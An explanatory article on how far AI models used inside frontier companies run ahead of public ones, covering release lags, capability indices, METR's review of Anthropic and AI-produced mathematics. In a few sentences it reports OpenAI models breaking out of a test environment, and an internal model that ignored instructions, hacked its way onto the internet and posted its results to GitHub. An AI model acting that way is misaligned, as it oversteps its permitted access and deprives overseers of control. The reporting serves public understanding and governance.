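# The gap between visible AI performance and progress inside AI companies, and its effect on governance

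## What is the gap between visible and internal AI progress?

The gap between visible and internal AI progress is the difference between the AI that the public can observe and the AI that exists inside the companies that build it. These companies are called frontier developers, the handful of firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Every model they build starts as an internal model, which nobody outside the firm can use, and some stay internal. Customers, journalists and most officials judge the technology by the models on sale.

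Outsiders know about AI progress inside companies mostly from what the companies tell them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a post that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge how quickly progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the frontier developers. ETV Bharat reproduced the post in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

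### From training to release

Developing a model starts with pretraining. Engineers run a very large body of text, code and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the network gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of the data. After weeks or months on a large cluster of chips, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. Only the developer's staff can see how good it is. A chip supplier or power company may know that a large training run is under way, but not how well the resulting model performs.

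Post-training makes the base model usable. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers also use post-training to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders see little more of the model during post-training than they did before it, although contractors who grade answers may see samples.

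Employees can begin to use a model while post-training continues. The release lag is the time from this first internal use to public release. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the company released it in 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Access can also be uneven inside a company, ranging from the whole workforce to a few teams or executives, according to Apollo's summary of the report (2025).

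Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Staff probe the model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and a developer may invite a few outside evaluators on terms that limit what they can publish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, had this kind of access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, including benchmark scores for models that the public could not use. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had the right to strike any non-public information. Testing is not guaranteed to come before internal use, and Stix and colleagues expected developers to discover many of a system's abilities and faults by working with it.

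Some models then go to selected customers, researchers or public bodies, who can try them on their own problems. This gives the first information about a model that doesn't come from its developer, but the developer still chooses who gets access and sets the terms. After public release, anyone with an account can use the model, independent researchers can run their own tests, and users can complain. However, they can use only the finished product, because the developer usually keeps the base model and the versions without safeguards internal.

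Several models can be partway along this path at once. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, and Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in their research. METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released.

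A company can even plan to skip the last stages. Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is an AI system far beyond human ability, has described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory. Stix and colleagues inferred that it will very likely keep every system it builds along the way in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI do sell their models, but their employees have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). This Axios report is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

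### How an internal system differs from the public one

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing work, so a tool still under construction does not count. A model is just the trained network, while a system also includes the instructions, databases, filters and tools around it. The same model can therefore run both a public chatbot with safeguards and an internal research assistant with far fewer.

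The public system is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They do this because the users are employees, the company controls the environment, and safeguards often make a model less capable.

Permissions differ as well. An outside customer reaches the model through a metered interface that logs each request. Stix and colleagues sort the wider permissions that an internal system might hold into three loose groups:

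- **Access:** reading the company's code, research or security arrangements, and drawing on its computing power.
- **Write:** producing new code, including the code that trains later models.
- **Execute:** putting that code into effect, possibly faster than a human engineer can review it.

An internal AI system with the necessary access could propose an experiment, write the program for it, launch the run and merge the result into the company's software. Employees may also rewrite the system's standing instructions or set one AI system to direct others. Because no customer depends on a stable version, employees can change the system from day to day, so an assessment may describe a different system from the one in use a month later.

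It is hard to establish how much of this happens at any given company. Stix and colleagues called their comparison speculative and found no public evidence about the permissions that internal systems hold. Kwon and Casper wrote with more confidence nine months later, but they too relied on what company heads had chosen to say. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that AI had generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code and that its model Claude was taking "this very active role in designing the next Claude". METR's later inspection supports the general picture at Anthropic, where it found that people still controlled the research and AI models worked mostly as their assistants.

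This research use makes internal deployment more than an early look at the next product. If a company's best system helps build its successors, choices about that system affect which public models appear and how soon. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason.

Internal use also leaves fewer traces, because it usually produces none of the user reports, independent research and press coverage that public use produces whether or not the developer cooperates. The most notorious exception is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

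### Benchmarks, indices and system cards

Comparing an internal model with a public one requires measuring both. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and FrontierMath consists of mathematical problems that take experts hours or days. Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer separate them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers also sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to ordinary work.

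A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. The essayist Todd counted 37 benchmarks in it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch's statistical method jointly estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. The expected score is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve towards full marks as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if results from other models link the tests. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 means little except in comparison with other scores.

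Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which draws on the company's internal benchmarks. AECI and ECI scores are not interchangeable, and outsiders cannot recalculate an AECI score because they lack access to those benchmarks and to unreleased models.

Anthropic has published AECI results in system cards. A system card is a developer's account of a model's capabilities, the tests that the developer and any outside evaluators ran, and the safeguards in place. The card can be long and frank, but the developer decides what goes in. Developers normally publish the card when they release the model, so a model that stays internal may never have a public one.

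### Three gaps

Complaints about hidden AI progress tend to run together three shortfalls with different causes.

The **release gap** is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check such a proof line by line without access to the model, but they can't learn from it how often the model failed, how much help it had, or how well it would do on other tasks. Such a result therefore shows that a release gap exists, but not how large it is.

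The **perception gap** is improvement in released models that users don't notice and public tests don't measure. Between January and October 2025, the share of questions that leading systems answered correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. A person who used a chatbot to tidy up emails then would have had little chance to notice the change. Bengio and colleagues also describe how people get used to each advance so quickly that they find it hard to judge the rate of progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a novelty in January 2025 and an everyday tool by October.

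The **disclosure gap** is what a company knows about its models and their development that outsiders do not. In August 2026, Anthropic produced a private and a public version of a report on the risks of its models. METR read both for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could publish little of its evidence for this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

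Closing one of these gaps can leave the others unchanged. If a developer released its best internal model tomorrow, the release gap would vanish, but most people would ask the new model the same questions they had asked the old one, and only the company would know how it had trained the model and how much AI had contributed to the work. A company can also disclose a model without releasing it. Readers of METR's assessment learned that Anthropic had three further models, though they could not use any of them. Better public tests would narrow the perception gap, but outsiders can run them only on models they can access.

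### How the concern took shape

Writers had raised parts of the problem earlier, but it became a subject of its own in 2025. The journalist Garrison Lovely described the perception gap in an essay for TIME. On 17 April Apollo Research published the report by Stix and colleagues. In its summary, Apollo called the governance of internal systems a "critical blind spot" and argued that companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. In October the team behind the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries, issued an update ahead of schedule. Bengio and colleagues, who led that work, said the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

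The gap became a political issue in 2026. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face attack and some of the year's other serious safety incidents, so lawmakers faced harm from systems that no customer had used. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relied largely on internal and external auditors. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll combined the two topics, its result doesn't show whether voters were worried about hidden models or electricity bills.

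Mills' article on unreleased models appeared three weeks after the election and drew a more specific response. According to *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* (IBTimes UK), Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called waiting until the new year indefensible. AP expected any legislation to struggle to pass, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Congress nonetheless had three substantial frontier AI proposals by 4 December, one still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced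 models and let the government block dangerous ones.

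## How far ahead of public models are the ones inside the companies?

A developer's best internal model is ahead of its best public one by roughly as much as the developer has improved its models during the release lag. But companies seldom publish when staff first used a model. Outsiders can usually date only the first public sign of it, such as a result the company announced, so most known lags are minimums.

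### Release lags since GPT-4

The usual reference point is GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI had few close competitors then. It announced its later reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, in April 2025, and staff must have had it before the announcement. The released model also differed slightly from the one OpenAI had shown. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, found that the final o3 performed worse than a preview version it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*.

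In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Because this was a research model, outsiders can't easily match it to a later release, and the lag between the two is unknown.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced skills useful for attacking computer systems, is one of the better documented cases from 2026. Anthropic's staff could use it for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ordinary customers may have waited longer, since a model isn't always on sale when it is announced. Maheshwari and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use before a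 possible release as normal at frontier companies.

OpenAI kept another model internal for longer. In May 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July it disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn the same model from internal use, partly because the model had ignored instructions, hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub. That incident happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, so the model was in use by mid-May at the latest. By late July OpenAI's staff had access to the model again, but it had still not been released to the public.

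GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main release of 2026, existed inside the company for at least a month before its release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, which it called the company's next major model. The post was online by 1 August, when the software developer Willison (2026) discussed it on his blog. Astra was released in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI's post also mentioned the May model but didn't say whether it was an early version of Astra. If it was, the lag was closer to four months than to one.

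Another OpenAI model, which the company has not named, first became known in September 2026, when OpenAI said the model had resolved more than 100 open problems in mathematics, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mills still counted it among the unreleased models on 24 November, so its lag would be about two months or more. The table below counts the lag for Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 from the end of training.

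| Model | First dated sign of it | Public release | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months | Stix and colleagues |
| o3 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months, nearly | OpenAI's announcements |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | No clear match | Unknown | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | At least six weeks before announcement | Announced April 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Maheshwari and colleagues |
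| Model behind the Erdős result (OpenAI) | Mid-May 2026 | Still internal in late July | At least 10 weeks | Transformer |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 1 month | OpenAI, Axios |
| Model behind the 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Apparently still internal on 24 November | About 2 months or more | International Business Times Australia, Mills |
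| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Training ended July 2026 | Still internal on 5 November | 3 to 4 months since training | The Indian Express |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | Training ended August–September 2026 | Still internal on 5 November | 1 to 3 months since training | The Indian Express |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | Training ended September–October 2026 | Still internal on 5 November | Up to 2 months since training | The Indian Express |

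These lags do not form a trend. They are measured from first staff use for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, from a public announcement for o3 and Astra, and from the end of training for Anthropic's three models. Half of the models had not reached the public when the count stopped, so their lags could only grow. The count also omits any model that never led to an announcement, an incident or an outside review. The figures for 2026 are equally compatible with lags as long as GPT-4's and lags half that long.

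### What unreleased models have done in mathematics

The length of a lag is a poor guide to how much better the internal model is. Most of the public evidence on that difference comes from mathematics, where some results have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad result came from a test the company ran itself. It said its model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or other tools. Three former medallists graded the proofs. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year at under 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the achievement impressive but asked what each problem had cost and how the model differed from earlier ones. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had not disclosed such details.

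By February 2026 OpenAI had moved from contest questions to research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains an internal model's attempts at ten problems that specialists had set as a challenge for AI. At least two had been open for years before the specialists solved them. OpenAI acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The Erdős result came three months later. It disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and other mathematicians soon used it. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the disproof, including one by Bloom, Sawin and colleagues showing that another well-known conjecture, on sums and products, is false for the real numbers. OpenAI chose which papers to list, but outside researchers did the work, and they had reason to check the argument before relying on it.

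For the ten results from the internal Astra, OpenAI added formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the accepted rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture. The ten results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, on when an infinite group can be recovered from an algebra built from it, and better upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices for an earlier model. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model produced the Lean versions. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

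#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unnamed model. They fall into 372 families of related results, and one family can contain a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. There was fewer than one family for every ten problems, but this ratio isn't a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered insignificant, and some families may not correspond to a single problem.

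The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Most results came from one standard procedure and used, on average, computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by the paid service ChatGPT Pro. A result about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow that procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and did not publish the prompts.

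Checking began at once and found mistakes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which drew on the monitoring site Retraction Watch. Those 17 are about 2% of the collection, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

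OpenAI consulted a panel of independent mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, on how to release the work. The panel said the work included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it had not endorsed the findings. The work is best treated as a mix of machine-checked proofs and claims that have not yet been refereed.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed that its model solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In late November, Bloomberg's reporters still described the problem as one that AI may have solved.

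#### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked result came from Anthropic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, which is too much for any person to read, so the checking relied almost entirely on software and took about a day.

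The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked Alpöge's proof. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted its statement of the hypothesis long before Alpöge used it. Dozens of people compiled his code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

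Andrew Sutherland of MIT verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the stronger result Alpöge also claimed, the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

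By early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the proof but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge has admitted that he does not follow every argument. These doubts concern the prize and how well people understand the proof, while the correctness of the classical result is about as secure as software can make it.

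Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Using the proof to measure the release gap would require giving a public model the same problem, guidance and computing budget. OpenAI's ten results from August have a similar limitation, because the company did not report how its public models had done on the same problems.

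### Multiplying the rate of progress by the lag

A rough size for the gap can come from arithmetic instead. If a company's models improve by *r* points a year on a capabilities index, and it releases each model *L* years after it is ready, then:

average release gap = *r* × *L*

The best public models have been improving by about 15 points a year on the ECI. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If progress inside the companies runs at 15 points a year and public models trail internal ones by two months, the gap is 2.5 points. At 30 points a year and a lag of six months, it is 15 points. These examples are illustrative, since neither lag is a measured average and 30 points a year is double the recent public pace.

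| Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 4 months | 5 points | 10 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 15 points |

A gap of 15 points is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. Customers would be using the equivalent of GPT-5 while the company's staff had the equivalent of Astra. Someone used to the pace of public models would think the internal model was a year ahead, although the company had had it for only six months.

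The gap can widen even if the lag stays the same. Doubling the rate of progress, for example, doubles every figure in the table. Fast progress at a constant rate doesn't widen the average gap, which grows only if progress speeds up or the lag lengthens. When the rate is changing, *r* should be the average rate over the lag, because the gap consists of the improvements made in that period.

Each new model also raises performance in a single step, so the gap on a given day can be far from the average. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and releases each one after two months. An outsider who compared the company's best public and internal models on a given day would find no gap half the time, when the best model is already public, and a 5-point gap the other half. The average is 2.5 points, as the formula gives.

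OpenAI's data allow the same calculation with estimated rates, although on a different scale. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on part of its own code. Log-perplexity is a base model's average error in predicting the next fragment of data it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the results. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the public base model were two months behind the internal one, its error would be higher by about 0.004 at the earlier rate and 0.026 at the later one. A six-month lag at the later rate gives a gap of 0.078, which is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of roughly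 0.99 and 0.91.

The recent slope could be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using little held-out data. He also points out that the measure leaves out post-training, which he thinks accounts for nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

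A small difference in score can still matter a great deal in practice. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and reports that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. If abilities appear that abruptly, a public model and an internal one could have similar scores even though only the internal one can do research mathematics. Lawmakers can use an index to estimate how far apart two models are, but not to determine which new abilities the stronger one has.

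### Competition and open-weight models

Competition pushes AI companies to release their models quickly. The lead on the ECI has changed hands about every seven weeks. At that pace, a company that held back its best model for six months would see the lead change three or four times while it sold an ageing product. Few firms with large computing bills would do that willingly. The gap between internal and public models can close quickly. OpenAI released Astra a month after the ten mathematical results, which gave its staff a short advantage. The released version may still have differed from the internal one in its safeguards or in the computing power available to customers.

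Open-weight models add to the pressure. Their developers publish the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. These models trail the best public ones by about four months, so a leading company that stopped releasing new models could expect a free rival to match its current product in about that time. Once an ability is in a downloadable model, the original developer cannot withdraw it from the public. This limits how long a company can keep an ability scarce, provided other developers can work out how to reproduce it.

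Together, these facts are strong evidence that companies' internal models are not secretly years ahead of public ones. A lead of several years would require every serious competitor, including the developers of open-weight models, to hold back its best models too.

Both comparisons are much weaker evidence about a gap of months, because they involve only models that the public can use. If three companies each released every model two months after it was ready, the lead on the public index would change hands exactly as often as if they released every model immediately, because all the dates would move by the same two months. Frequent changes of leader therefore show that companies release models often, but not that the released models are the best they have.

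The four-month figure likewise measures how far open-weight models are behind the best public model. With a two-month release lag, they would be about six months behind the best internal model, or 7.5 points at 15 points a year. If the leading companies all held back their best models at the same time, open-weight models could catch up with the best public ones, and the public would appear to be losing nothing even as the gap to the internal models grew.

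### The evidence for a widening gap

To show that the release gap has widened, we would need scores on the same scale for a company's best internal and best public models from at least two dates. OpenAI's log-perplexity data come close to providing this for one date. Cotra and Denain plot an internal OpenAI model separately from the public ones and leave it out of their fitted lines. TheZvi reads the plot as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. No earlier internal model is marked in the same way, so we can't tell whether this gap has grown.

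METR obtained results for several unreleased Anthropic models, which give a longer view of the company's progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi argues that these results rule out a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress at the old rate, an explanation that the public models alone could support. If he is right, people who look only at public models miss part of the acceleration as well as the newest models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so if public models stayed the same number of months behind internal ones, the capability gap would be nearly twice as large as it used to be.

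This inference is weak because the lag may have shrunk. If a company's progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year while its lag fell from four months to two, the gap would stay at 5 points. The dated cases don't rule that out. GPT-4 stayed inside OpenAI for six months when there was little competition, while the only firm minimum for Astra is one month. Anthropic's Model 2 suggests the lag hasn't shrunk, since it remained unreleased at least three months after training, but one company's unreleased model is weak evidence of a trend.

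Employees also describe a wide gap. Sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, but gave no scores or dates that could show whether the gap had grown. For weeks or months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had better models than the public could use. It is more likely than not that the gap widened during the year, because the evidence for faster progress is better than the evidence for shorter lags. This is an inference from the speed of progress, and nobody has published a direct measurement of it.

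## Is progress inside the companies speeding up?

Public models improved in 2026 at about the same rate as they had since 2024, roughly 15 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index. Data from inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies have been speeding up. Both findings can be true because the index leaves out the newest models and tracks only the best score any company has reached.

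Public data show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, tested for this pattern on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a curve that steepens over time, and compared how well each predicted results that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of the four measures. The data from Anthropic and OpenAI would be evidence of a further acceleration.

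### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from the company's own use of AI, and whether bottlenecks might slow progress.

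Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, training records, headcount, staff surveys, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, and figures on code output and spending on running AI agents. TheZvi reproduces METR's list of this material. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did analysis for the study, so METR relied on the company for some of the labour as well as the records.

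*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the three unreleased models in the study, Models 2, 3 and 4. The scores are therefore Anthropic's own, although METR saw sample tasks and answers. An unreleased model has no launch date, so it is dated from the day when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

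METR took no payment for the work but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division, according to Bot Mutiny.

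### The estimate of 1.9

METR's main calculation compares how fast Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's version of Epoch's index, rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain before October 2025

The estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a company that used to gain 15 points a year would now gain about 28.5. METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

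Anthropic had already published a lower figure of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval, but the added models matter more for the shape of the trend. When Mythos Preview was the newest data point, Todd warned that its high score might be a fluke, since a single result should barely change the best estimate of a trend. The later models weaken that objection.

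The estimate also depends on where the analyst puts the bend in the line. Anthropic did a similar calculation in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. The ratio was 1.86 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 with the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, because the new slope then came almost entirely from the jump to Mythos. Having more models after the bend makes such a swing less likely, which is another reason data on unreleased models is valuable.

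METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Some of those assumptions have a large effect. For example, the data alone don't settle how far apart the hardest tasks should lie on the scale, and the wider the spacing, the more points a model gains when it starts to solve them. When METR varied this spacing, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

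Including models from every developer brought the figure down to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the difference and did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading.

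Anthropic was also progressing slowly before late 2025, and a company that is catching up can double its own rate of progress without speeding up the field. Suppose a rival has a score of 150 and gains 15 points a year, while Anthropic has a score of 140 and gains 30. Anthropic would need eight months to catch up, during which the best public score would still rise at 15 points a year. This could explain part of the difference between Epoch's steady trend and METR's result, even if neither Anthropic nor its rival was hiding anything.

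METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. The majority would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They limited the conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, may have been slower. But METR also noted that the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical impact, and that some growth rates had recently risen again.

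The evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is good, but the figure of 1.9 is uncertain. METR's findings are better summarized as a range from slightly faster to three times as fast, with about twice as fast most likely.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute had not started growing faster, and steady growth in compute can explain only steady progress.

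METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, this share implies that it would be improving them at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. This calculation assumes that the causes act independently, but AI tools may be more useful to a company that is also hiring good researchers. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on AI's share, according to Brinsa.

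The interviews suggest how AI might be helping. One researcher told METR that implementing a single idea could once take a day or two, so staff left some experiments untried. Brinsa reports that with AI assistance they tested far more ideas. Most of the help was with this kind of work. ETV Bharat reported that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

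Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers.

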